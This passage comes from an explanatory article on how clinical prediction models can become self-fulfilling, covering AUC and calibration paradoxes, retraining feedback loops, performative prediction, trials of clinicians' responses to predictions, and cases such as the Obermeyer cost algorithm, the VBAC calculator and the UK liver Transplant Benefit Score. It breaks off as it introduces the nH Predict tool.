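| Policy | Slow-growing: survived / died | Fast-growing: survived / died |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 / 40 | 20 / 80 |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC of a model with one yes-or-no feature is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of survivors whom the model ranked as likely to survive, which here means those who had slow-growing tumours. Specificity is the share of patients who died whom it ranked as unlikely to survive.

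- Before the change, sensitivity is 60/100 and specificity is 60/100, so the AUC is (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60.
- After the change, sensitivity is 60/80 and specificity is 80/120, so the AUC is (0.75 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.71.

Deaths rise from 100 to 120, yet the model's ranking looks more accurate because all 20 extra deaths occur among patients it had already ranked low.

The hospital could instead have treated only the fast-growing tumours. Then 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones would have survived, the same as when everyone had radiotherapy, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects. The AUC would have stayed at 0.60. A manager who chose the policy with the higher AUC would choose the other one, under which 20 more patients die.

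The hospital mistakenly treated a poor prognosis as a sign that treatment would not help. Balcarcel and colleagues make the same point about ECMO, the blood-oxygenating machine in their transplant example. A high predicted risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but another patient with the same risk might benefit from it.

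### When a higher AUC is a bad sign

The radiotherapy result does not depend on the particular numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall when the hospital adopts the model. When the outcome is survival, this covers any treatment that helps some patients and hurts neither group. Adopting the model is harmful if the hospital then stops treating a group that the treatment helps, or starts treating a group that it hurts.

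A model will be both self-fulfilling and harmful whenever a hospital that used to treat everyone starts using it to reserve treatment for patients with a better predicted prognosis, even though the treatment also helps those with a worse one. This is true whatever the model's AUC on the old records, so a developer who tests it carefully on past patients from several hospitals learns nothing about whether the new policy will do harm.

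Doctors do reserve treatments in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the examples of ventilators during a pandemic and prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In other areas, doctors give more treatment to patients at higher risk, as with cholesterol-lowering drugs. If the drug works, it narrows the gap in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients, so the model's AUC falls.

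A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simple hospital, the old policy and the aim of the new one settle which it is:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Old policy | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
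| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The inference works because only one group's treatment changes. In the radiotherapy case, patients with slow-growing tumours had the same care before and after, so their survival rate stayed fixed. The AUC could rise only if the two groups' survival rates moved further apart, so the other group's rate must have fallen.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues checked the table by calculating AUCs for several thousand combinations of assumed values, such as how common the feature is and how well the treatment works. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment had a moderate effect and helped both groups about equally, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Because the researchers chose the grid of values, the share of harmful models in it does not estimate how many hospitals have such a model.

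The table also depends heavily on the uniform past policy. Suppose doctors used to give radiotherapy to a random half of each group, and now give it to everyone with a slow-growing tumour and no one with a fast-growing one. Treatment then changes for both groups, and the next table compares two possible sets of treatment effects.

| Survival without and with treatment | Survivors before | Survivors after | AUC |
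|---|---|---|---|
| Slow 50% and 60%, fast 20% and 40% | 85 | 80 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Slow 40% and 60%, fast 30% and 40% | 85 | 90 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The AUC rises by a similar amount in both cases, but five more patients die in one and five fewer in the other. Life support after cardiac arrest is a mixed case of this kind, because doctors have long continued it for some patients and withdrawn it from others, and have not chosen at random.

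Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed past policies to future work, along with models that use many features or a continuous measurement. They assume that the mix of patients stays the same and that staff follow the threshold exactly. A model could also harm a group that its predictors do not identify, and an analysis with one feature cannot detect that harm. They recommend the table only for judging a model that a hospital has already put into use without a proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer randomised trials.

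### Checking calibration

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy case. A model fitted to the old records predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. After the hospital changes its policy, survival is still 60% for slow-growing tumours but only 20% for fast-growing ones.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old records and the hospital uses it to decide to treat one group and not the other. The model will still be calibrated afterwards only if, in each group, either the treatment policy stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The 40% prediction would have remained correct only if 40 of the 100 patients had survived without radiotherapy, which would mean that radiotherapy did not improve the group's survival.

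They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it is not useful for treatment decisions. This holds for decisions that affect the predicted outcome, but a decision can also matter in other ways. Treating only fast-growing tumours leaves survival at 60% and 40%, so the model stays calibrated, but this policy spares 100 patients the side effects of a treatment that would not have helped them.

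A model can lose calibration because its use helps patients. In another version of the example, the hospital had never offered radiotherapy, and 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survived. It builds a model on those records, starts giving this group radiotherapy, and 40% survive. The prediction is again wrong by 20 percentage points, this time because the hospital is saving lives. A monitoring report that gives only the size of the error would make the two hospitals look the same. The direction of the error distinguishes them, provided nothing else has changed. In practice, the patients may have become sicker or other care may have improved, so a comparison over time is weaker evidence than a trial.

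The theorem applies to the 100 comatose patients, for whom the 4% model stays calibrated while doctors keep to their old policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition would not class that model as harmful, because it measures harm against the old policy. Even if some of the 80 patients whose treatment stopped could have recovered, patients like them were already dying before the hospital had a model. The definition therefore misses any harm from a model that persuades doctors to continue a bad practice they would otherwise have abandoned.

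### Two kinds of retraining loop

In the discussion so far, the model has stayed the same while care changed. Developers also retrain models on newer records, which can make a temporary error permanent.

In Balcarcel and colleagues' ECMO illustration, a hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted survival is below 10%, and retraining lowers the predicted survival of certain transplant patients from 9% to 0%. Suppose again that 15% of these patients would survive with ECMO and none would survive without it. The original 9% could have been accurate, because if 60% of the earlier patients had received ECMO, 9% of the whole group would have survived.

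Two hospitals that use the same 10% survival threshold for giving ECMO can end up with a lasting difference in survival because their first models differed by two percentage points. If the first model at one hospital predicts 9% survival for a group of patients, nobody in the group gets ECMO, nobody survives, and every later model predicts 0%. If the first model at the other hospital predicts 11%, perhaps because a few more of the earlier patients received ECMO, everyone in the group gets it, 15% survive, and every later model predicts 15%. Each hospital's later models are perfectly calibrated on its own patients.

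Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite loop, in which a model becomes "a victim of its own success". A model on a general ward predicts that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. When the hospital compares predictions with outcomes, the model's risk estimates seem too high. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, and staff may stop trusting it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign of success.

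The type of feedback loop depends on whether predicting a poor outcome leads to less treatment or more. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on such effects, contrasts a mortality model, which may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, with a readmission model, which may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital.

### Why a stable model need not be a good one

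Computer scientists study both loops under the name performative prediction, which *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced to machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, developers assume that their choice of model does not change the data. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on a model with parameters θ. They distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data that its own use produces.

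A stable model can still be harmful, because stability means only that its predictions keep matching the outcomes of the patients it is used on. In the ECMO example, the 0% model and the 15% model are both stable, and retraining cannot reveal that one of them causes avoidable deaths.

Choosing the performatively optimal model does not solve this if "error" means ordinary prediction error. The 15% model has a Brier score of about 0.13, because nobody can tell in advance which patients will survive. The 0% model scores zero, because everyone dies as predicted. The performatively optimal model is therefore the one under which no patient survives. Perdomo and colleagues' framework allows other measures of error, so a developer could choose one that counts deaths, but the model would then no longer be judged on predictive accuracy alone.

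A less extreme version of the same effect appears in Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. It translates easily into medicine. Suppose that without a model 70% of patients with a good sign recover and 30% of those with a bad sign. Staff try harder for patients with better scores, so each percentage point by which a prediction lies above or below 50% shifts actual recovery by 0.2 points in the same direction. Write μ for the original distance from 50%, here 0.2, and ε for the strength of the influence, also 0.2. The distance from 50% in the stable and optimal models is then

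stable: μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25

optimal: μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.33.

For patients with the bad sign, the stable model predicts that 25% will recover, and 25% do. The optimal model predicts 17%, but 23% recover. Its overly pessimistic prediction lowers the recovery rate in this group, and its optimistic prediction for the other group raises the rate there. Both changes make outcomes easier to predict, which more than offsets the inaccuracy of the predicted percentages.

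Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a single stable model. It requires

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss function curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the loss function's slope can change. Informally, retraining settles on a stable model if people react mildly to small changes in the model. If the loss also changes only gradually with the data, the stable and optimal models are close to each other.

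A treatment threshold violates the condition because even a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in the outcome. In the ECMO example, moving a prediction from 9.9% to 10.1% changes survival from 0% to 15%, and any smaller step across the threshold would have the same effect. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may then never converge. In their example, the outcome always happens when the prediction is below one half and never happens otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

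*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. It also explains that developers tend to end up with stable models because they can check stability using only the data that arise from a model's use, whereas checking optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every other possible model.

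A hospital often most needs to compare using a model with not using one. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, point out that Perdomo and colleagues never consider the case with no model in use, so their framework cannot define the effect of introducing one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on accuracy. It shows how to find models that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, and asks whether such models are valuable.

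### Updating a model that helps

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) studies the loop in which patients with high risk scores get more help. It uses the term "naive updating" for fitting a new score to the latest outcomes, without accounting for the care that the old score prompted, and then replacing the old score with the new one.

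In one example, a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. Doctors see the danger from the first risk score and take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. A developer then fits a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes. Many patients listed as taking the drug had stopped, so the new score underestimates the drug's risk.

A simple calculation shows where repeated updating can lead. Suppose a patient has a 60% risk of emergency admission without extra help, and staff do more for patients with higher scores, so that

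actual risk = 60% − half the score.

The first score, fitted before anyone intervened, is 60%. Staff respond, and the risk drops to 30%. The updated score is therefore 30%, so staff do less and the risk rises to 45%. The next scores are 45%, 37.5% and about 41%, and the scores eventually settle at 40%.

The final score is perfectly accurate, because a score of 40% prompts just enough help to bring the risk down to 40%. Liley and colleagues describe such a score as predicting its own effect. A doctor who mistook it for the patient's underlying risk would be wrong, since that risk is still 60%. In this example, the patient would have been better off if the hospital had never updated the score, because the original, though it looked out of date, kept the risk at 30%. However, staff have limited time, and the help this patient loses might do more good for others.

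If staff respond twice as strongly, lowering the risk by the whole score, the scores keep alternating between 60% and 0%, and the patient gets a lot of help in one period and none in the next. Liley and colleagues prove a general result about the function h that turns one score into the next. If higher scores always bring more help, and help always lowers risk, then h slopes downwards and has exactly one point where the next score equals the current one. Successive scores jump from one side of that point to the other. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, they end up alternating between two values, unless they started exactly at the point. In the first calculation the slope was −0.5, which is shallow enough for the scores to settle.

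These results don't carry over directly to life support or the ECMO rule, where a higher predicted risk of death leads to less treatment. In these cases h slopes upwards, so successive scores move in one direction instead of overshooting. They can settle at more than one level, as they did at 0% and 15% in the two ECMO hospitals, and the danger is that they settle at the wrong one without anyone noticing.

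Liley and colleagues also prove that a model's measured performance can get worse from one version to the next even when the method for fitting it improves. A hospital that relied on measured performance might reject a better model.

Liley and colleagues propose several remedies. Developers could model the interventions explicitly, or withhold scores from staff for a random group of patients. They could also keep the old score in use and add the new one to it. In the example, staff would first act on the score of 60%, lowering the risk to 30%, and then respond to the second score of 30% as the remaining risk. Under some conditions this gradually brings everyone to the same level of risk, though Liley and colleagues note that the total cost could be very large.

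### Simulations with hospital records

Mathematical examples can show that a loop is possible but not how quickly it would damage a realistic model. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, a simulation using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury. The prediction window was the first five days after admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

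The researchers simulated clinicians acting on the predictions, varying how often the clinicians acted and how well their interventions worked. They set each model's threshold so that the model flagged 90% of the patients who had the outcome, then measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did not flag.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a mortality model, then retrain it once | Specificity fell by 9% to 39% |
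| Use a kidney injury model, then build a new mortality model | The mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower |
| Use both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Lower specificity means more false alarms. If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, for example, false alarms per 1,000 survivors would double from 200 to 400.

Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, an announcement by the researchers' institution, explains the mechanism behind three scenarios. In the first, successful treatment makes alarming measurements look harmless, as in the early warning paradox. In the second, a model for one outcome distorts the data for another, because preventing a complication can also prevent the death that would have followed it. A developer who builds a mortality model may not know that the hospital was using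 a different model when it collected the records. In the third, acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which makes another model's prediction out of date.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every setting. They recommended that hospitals record when a prediction has influenced a patient's care. According to ACP Internist, they also recommended that developers simulate their updating strategy at each site before using it.

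The study is several years old and tested only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive care data, so it does not cover newer models that generate whole patient records. Its ranges are wide because the researchers had to assume how often clinicians would follow the model and how much that would help patients, and they acknowledge that hospitals rarely know either in advance. The researchers considered interventions that help high-risk patients, so the results apply to the feedback loop in which successful treatment makes a model look wrong, and do not measure the harm from withholding treatment.

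*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a loop that reinforces predictions in a system that recommends online content. Each positive decision raised the probability of the outcome by 20%, and each negative decision lowered it by the same amount. The model started out unbiased, but with repeated retraining its predictions drifted away from people's actual interests. After about 10,000 steps, the average error levelled off at roughly 0.2 in one group and −0.2 in the other, about the size of the assumed effect. If the same holds in medicine, a reinforcing loop can shift a prediction only about as far as treatment can change the outcome, so the shift could be very large for life support but only small for a minor drug.

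Retraining can sometimes improve a model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months gave no further gain. Performance fell mainly between 2020 and 2022, when the Covid pandemic changed who came to hospital. In this simulation the changes came from outside the model, and retraining on newer data improved its predictions.

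When a model's accuracy falls at a hospital, its developer may not know whether the underlying population has changed or staff interventions have changed the outcomes. Liley and colleagues say that naive updating mistakes the effects of intervention for a change in the population. To tell the two apart, developers generally need to measure each patient more often, both before and after staff respond.

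### How much depends on the clinicians

Theory can settle some questions without patient data, because one counterexample can disprove a general rule. The radiotherapy case disproves the rule that a model is safe if its AUC does not fall once the model is in use, but it cannot show how many hospitals have a model that is unsafe despite a stable AUC. Simulations start from real patient data, but researchers still choose the treatment effect and how clinicians behave, and the size of the result depends on those choices.

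In the ECMO example, whether the 10% rule keeps excluding transplant patients can depend on how often clinicians override it. If they override it for 10 of every 100 patients, and 15% of those 10 survive while the other 90 die, overall survival is 1.5%. The next model then predicts 1.5%, and the rule still excludes the group. To raise the prediction back to 10%, clinicians would have to give ECMO to two-thirds of the patients the rule excludes.

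The hospital could still detect the error if doctors overrode the rule for a few patients. If it analysed these treated patients separately, it would see survival of around 15% instead of 1.5%. With only 10 such patients a year, it would need several years of records to be reasonably sure, and it would have to consider whether doctors had picked the most promising cases. If doctors always followed the rule, the hospital would never get this evidence.

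## What happens when clinicians and institutions use predictions

No feedback loop forms if a doctor ignores a model's prediction, or believes it but doesn't change the patient's treatment. Randomised trials have measured how much clinicians respond to predictions. Most of these trials involved seriously ill patients, for whom a prediction of death could lead to less treatment.

### The SUPPORT trial

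Connors, Dawson and colleagues ran the best-known early test in five American teaching hospitals and published the results in 1995 as *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. They wanted to spare patients a long and painful death on machines. In the first phase, they observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses and found that only 47% of doctors knew when their patients preferred to avoid resuscitation. Almost half of the orders not to resuscitate were written within two days of death.

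The second phase was a trial with 4,804 patients that randomised doctors by specialty group. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of the patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, the likely result of resuscitation, and the likely level of disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also talked with the patient, family and staff about the prognosis and the patient's wishes.

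None of the five targeted outcomes improved. In the intervention group, 40% of patients discussed resuscitation with their doctors, compared with 37% in the control group. The adjusted ratio for orders not to resuscitate was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.15. For days spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death, it was 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07). These intervals rule out a large average change in care, but not a modest one.

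Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, examined ten explanations for the failure, including that doctors ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, and that it presented the information badly. They judged each one inadequate.

The result suggests that accurate estimates alone do not necessarily change care enough to become self-fulfilling. But beliefs about prognosis may still have influenced treatment. If doctors already expected roughly what the model predicted, they would have learned nothing new from the estimate, while their own expectations continued to shape care.

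### Linking a prediction to a request

In later trials, researchers told clinicians what to do with the prediction. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) used a model that estimated each cancer patient's risk of dying within 180 days. They wanted oncology staff to hold more "serious illness conversations", structured discussions of what patients understand about their illness and what matters to them.

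Nine clinics in Pennsylvania adopted the system in stages, in random order. Each week, clinicians got an email comparing how many conversations they and their colleagues had held, with a link to a list of up to six high-risk patients due the following week. Unless they had opted out, they also got a text message on the morning of the appointment reminding them to consider a conversation. The trial covered 14,607 patients. Clinicians recorded a conversation for 15.2% of appointments with high-risk patients, compared with 3.6% under usual care.

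The trial can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the emails and reminders. Conversations also became nearly 2 percentage points more common among patients the model had not flagged.

In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks and looked at the care of patients who had died.

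| Care before death | Usual care | Predictions and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the fall in late cancer treatment was statistically significant, and its size is uncertain because the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The odds of late treatment fell by about 30% in the raw figures, but by an estimated 75% after adjustment for clinic and time period. The raw fall was also larger among patients whom the algorithm had not flagged (12.9% to 6.3%) than among those it had (8.3% to 7.2%). The numbers in these subgroups are small, but they give little reason to credit the individual predictions with the fall.

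Manz and colleagues regard cancer treatment in the last two weeks of life as low-value care, so less of it may well be an improvement. But an analysis of patients who died can't show whether anyone died sooner because an oncologist stopped treatment after a warning. The model was good at finding patients at risk, since about 35% of those it flagged as high-risk died by the end of the study, compared with 3% of the others. Still, nearly two-thirds of the flagged patients were alive at that point.

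Limiting treatment has consequences sooner in intensive care. Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two prompts in the electronic record in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*. Their trial covered 3,500 hospital stays in which a patient with a chronic serious illness had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. One prompt asked doctors to record how well they expected the patient to function in six months. The other asked whether they had offered care focused on comfort and, if not, why not. Doctors made the prognosis themselves, without a model.

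Asking for a prognosis alone had no detectable effect, but asking about comfort care increased discharges to hospice (10.9% of patients, compared with 7.3% under usual care) and led to comfort care orders about a day earlier. There was no clear change in length of stay or hospital mortality.

Even so, a shift like this would change the labels for a future model. A patient who leaves hospital for a hospice counts as a survivor in hospital death records, although the doctors expected that patient to die soon. A model trained to predict death in hospital would therefore give similar patients a lower risk than a model trained before the shift.

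Other trials also found larger effects on conversations than on treatment. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of prompts to clinicians. In the randomised trials it pooled, prompts multiplied the odds of a recorded discussion by 2.2, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 20%. None of the five studies that measured length of stay found a change, and only 5 of 19 found more referrals to palliative care. Every randomised trial had at least some risk of bias. In Australia, *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* tested alerts about older hospital patients who might be near the end of life. Among 4,268 patients with a median age of 84, the alerts did not reduce admissions to intensive care.

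### Accepting a prediction without acting on it

Doctors can also accept a model's prognosis without changing their plans. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) gave 51 oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live, then saw a survival prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and estimated again.

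The share of accurate estimates rose from 55% to about 76%. Recommendations for palliative care and for planning future care changed by only about one percentage point each. Both are already standard advice in advanced lung cancer, so a better estimate may have given the oncologists little reason to change their recommendations. Whether to continue intensive treatment might depend more on prognosis.

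The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was within 33% of a figure from a prognostic index. When the algorithm gave a number of months, its range was centred on the same figure, so an oncologist who copied it would have been scored as accurate. When the algorithm showed only how a patient compared with the doctor's other patients, accuracy hardly changed. The experiment therefore measured how readily oncologists adopt an algorithm's number, and many of them adopted it.

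Clinicians' readiness to rely on a prediction is a problem if the prediction is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this readiness with deliberately biased models. Clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. According to Physician's Weekly, each of the 457 clinicians saw nine written cases, including two without AI as a baseline and six with predictions, half from a standard model and half from a systematically biased one.

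Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. Predictions from the standard model, shown with explanations, raised it by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the biased predictions. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

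These models are now old, so the modest gain from the good one is a poor guide to how much current systems can help. The loss from the biased one depends on how clinicians respond to advice. That loss could be smaller now that more clinicians have seen AI make mistakes, or larger because they have more reason to trust it.

In a follow-up study of 259 clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) examined treatment decisions. For the conditions for which the model's prediction was usually wrong, clinicians made the right choice 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time, the same as random guessing about whether to treat, when they saw the predictions.

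The researchers also tried hiding those predictions and showing a message that the model "defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left conditions untreated more often than they had without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. A hospital that hides uncertain prognoses can't assume that its doctors will decide as they would without a model.

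In both experiments, several physicians had reviewed the full records and established the diagnosis, so the researchers could identify the model's mistakes. A prognosis that leads to the withdrawal of life support can't be checked this way. Doctors may also be more careful with real patients than with the written cases in these experiments, where their answers affected no one's care.

Some developers now directly model the decision to withdraw treatment. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, presented 36 intensive care doctors with 25 hypothetical patients. For each patient, the doctors chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a week and reassess, or withdraw it. A statistical model of their choices then shows other doctors the expected decision for a new patient and which factors make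 that decision more or less likely.

The tool is explicitly a model of doctors' judgement, so nobody need mistake its output for a biological fact. Its most important inputs include the patient's values and the heart and lung damage the doctors expect after intensive care. But it is meant to help standardise decisions that now vary between doctors. If it succeeded, fewer patients would stay on treatment that most doctors would have stopped, and those patients provide the main evidence about whether stopping was right. Thoral and colleagues developed the tool without testing its effect on patients.

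### Cost as a measure of need

Many prediction tools have entered routine use without a randomised trial. A tool entrenches a belief if the belief shaped the outcomes the tool was trained on and people who act on its predictions produce more of the same outcomes. A tool can also do harm for simpler reasons, such as a label that measures the wrong thing or a rule that leaves out something important.

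In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients with complex illnesses for extra support. Its label, the cost of a patient's care, was badly chosen. The algorithm's users treated cost as a measure of need, but Black patients had lower costs than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, summarises the finding that Black patients were significantly sicker than White patients with the same risk score, and so were less likely to be selected for help.

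At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would have raised the proportion of automatically referred patients who were Black from about 18% to 47%.

Health systems relied on the assumption in the data that spending reflects need when they offered places in the programme. The study showed that this made selection unequal. It did not follow the patients who missed out to see whether their health suffered, and it did not show that the bias grew with each new version of the model.

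The predictions could reinforce themselves, because people left out of the programme may go on receiving less care and therefore costing less. However, the programme was meant to prevent expensive emergencies, so people in it might cost less too. The main fault, predicting cost instead of illness, is easier to correct than not knowing what would have happened to patients under a different decision. Developers can predict illness with records they already have, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, although diagnoses also depend on who gets to see a doctor.

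### Vaginal birth after caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or attempt a vaginal birth, which may still end in surgery. In 2007 William Grobman and colleagues published a calculator that American doctors came to use widely when advising women on this choice. It estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth from factors such as the woman's age, weight and previous births. It also included whether she was African American or Hispanic, either of which roughly halved her estimated odds of success. If the calculator gave a White woman a 75% chance, it gave an otherwise identical Black woman about 60%.

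The difference in success rates was present in the records, but the recorded outcomes depended on staff as well as on the women. During a slow labour, an obstetrician decides how long to wait before operating. If obstetricians expected Black women's labours to fail and operated sooner, their expectation affected the outcomes used to train the model. Differences between hospitals, untreated illness and poverty could have produced the same pattern, and the success rates alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

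Darshali Vyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the calculator's lower estimates could steer Black and Hispanic women towards surgery they did not need. This harm was plausible, but they did not base their argument on a measured rise in caesareans caused by the calculator.

It is also not obvious that such steering would reinforce the prediction. A woman who plans a repeat caesarean is missing from the data on attempted vaginal births, not counted as a failure, which is a case of selective labels. If only the most promising candidates attempted a vaginal birth, the recorded success rate for the group might even rise. The prediction would be more directly self-fulfilling if it made staff quicker to operate on women who did attempt a vaginal birth.

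In 2021 Grobman and colleagues published a version of the calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean that leaves out race and ethnicity. It added treatment for chronic high blood pressure as a predictor and ranked women by their chance of vaginal birth about as well as the old version. Two women who differ only in race now get the same estimate, but that estimate is still based on births in which doctors' expectations may have influenced the decision to operate.

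### The liver Transplant Benefit Score

In the UK, a prediction helps decide who is offered a donated liver. Before 2018, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and patients within a centre were ranked by estimated need. The national scheme that replaced this system uses a Transplant Benefit Score for most patients. One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant. In simplified form,

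benefit = expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one,

where both terms count only the next five years.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 4.6 of the next five years with a transplant and 3.2 without one, a benefit of 1.4 years. A 60-year-old who would live for 4.1 years with a transplant and 1.9 without one has a benefit of 2.2 years and ranks higher. The 30-year-old might have gained several decades, but the score doesn't count any years after the fifth.

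After the scheme began, a larger share of livers went to older patients. Death rates became more equal across age groups, and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting. Because the score determines the order of most offers, it very probably contributed to these changes. The dispute is largely about the scheme's aim. The result is defensible if the aim is to prevent deaths over the next few years, but there is good reason to object if it is to maximise years of life over a whole lifetime.

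Patients with liver cancer often have livers that still work fairly well, so a model may predict that they can wait, but meanwhile the tumour can grow until a transplant is no longer worthwhile. When NHSBT, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, reviewed the score, it defined one reference patient with cancer and one without. The patient with cancer had a single 2.6 cm tumour and a bilirubin level of 22. The other's level was 62, a sign of much worse liver function. Doctors and patients worried that the scheme offered too few livers to people with cancer.

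The five-year limit is a design choice that can disadvantage young patients even if every belief about patients is true. The waiting-list model, however, does depend on earlier treatment decisions. A transplant cuts short the record of a patient's survival on the waiting list, and surgeons under the old system tried to treat the sickest patients first, so predictions for those patients rely partly on assumptions.

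Retraining should partly correct an error here, rather than reinforce it. If the model overestimated how long some patients would survive without a transplant, their scores would be too low and more of them would die on the list. A model retrained on those deaths would predict shorter survival for similar patients and give them higher scores. This works only if the data include patients who leave the list because they have become too ill, and retraining would not address the five-year limit.

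The scheme's managers updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to the NHSBT monitoring report covering the scheme's first 90 months. In May 2023 they set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although it had been statistically significant. Inpatient status partly reflects a doctor's decision to admit someone. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy that took effect on 3 October 2025, lists changes to the number of livers accepted at one time and to the criteria for splitting a liver between two patients, but none to the benefit score.

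### nH Predict

An insurer can use a prediction to end a patient's care even if the doctor's opinion has not changed. The nH Predict tool estimates how much care an older person will need after leaving hospital, such as rehabilitation in a nursing home, by comparing that person with earlier patients. It also gives a target discharge date, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private companies provide government-funded health insurance to older Americans.

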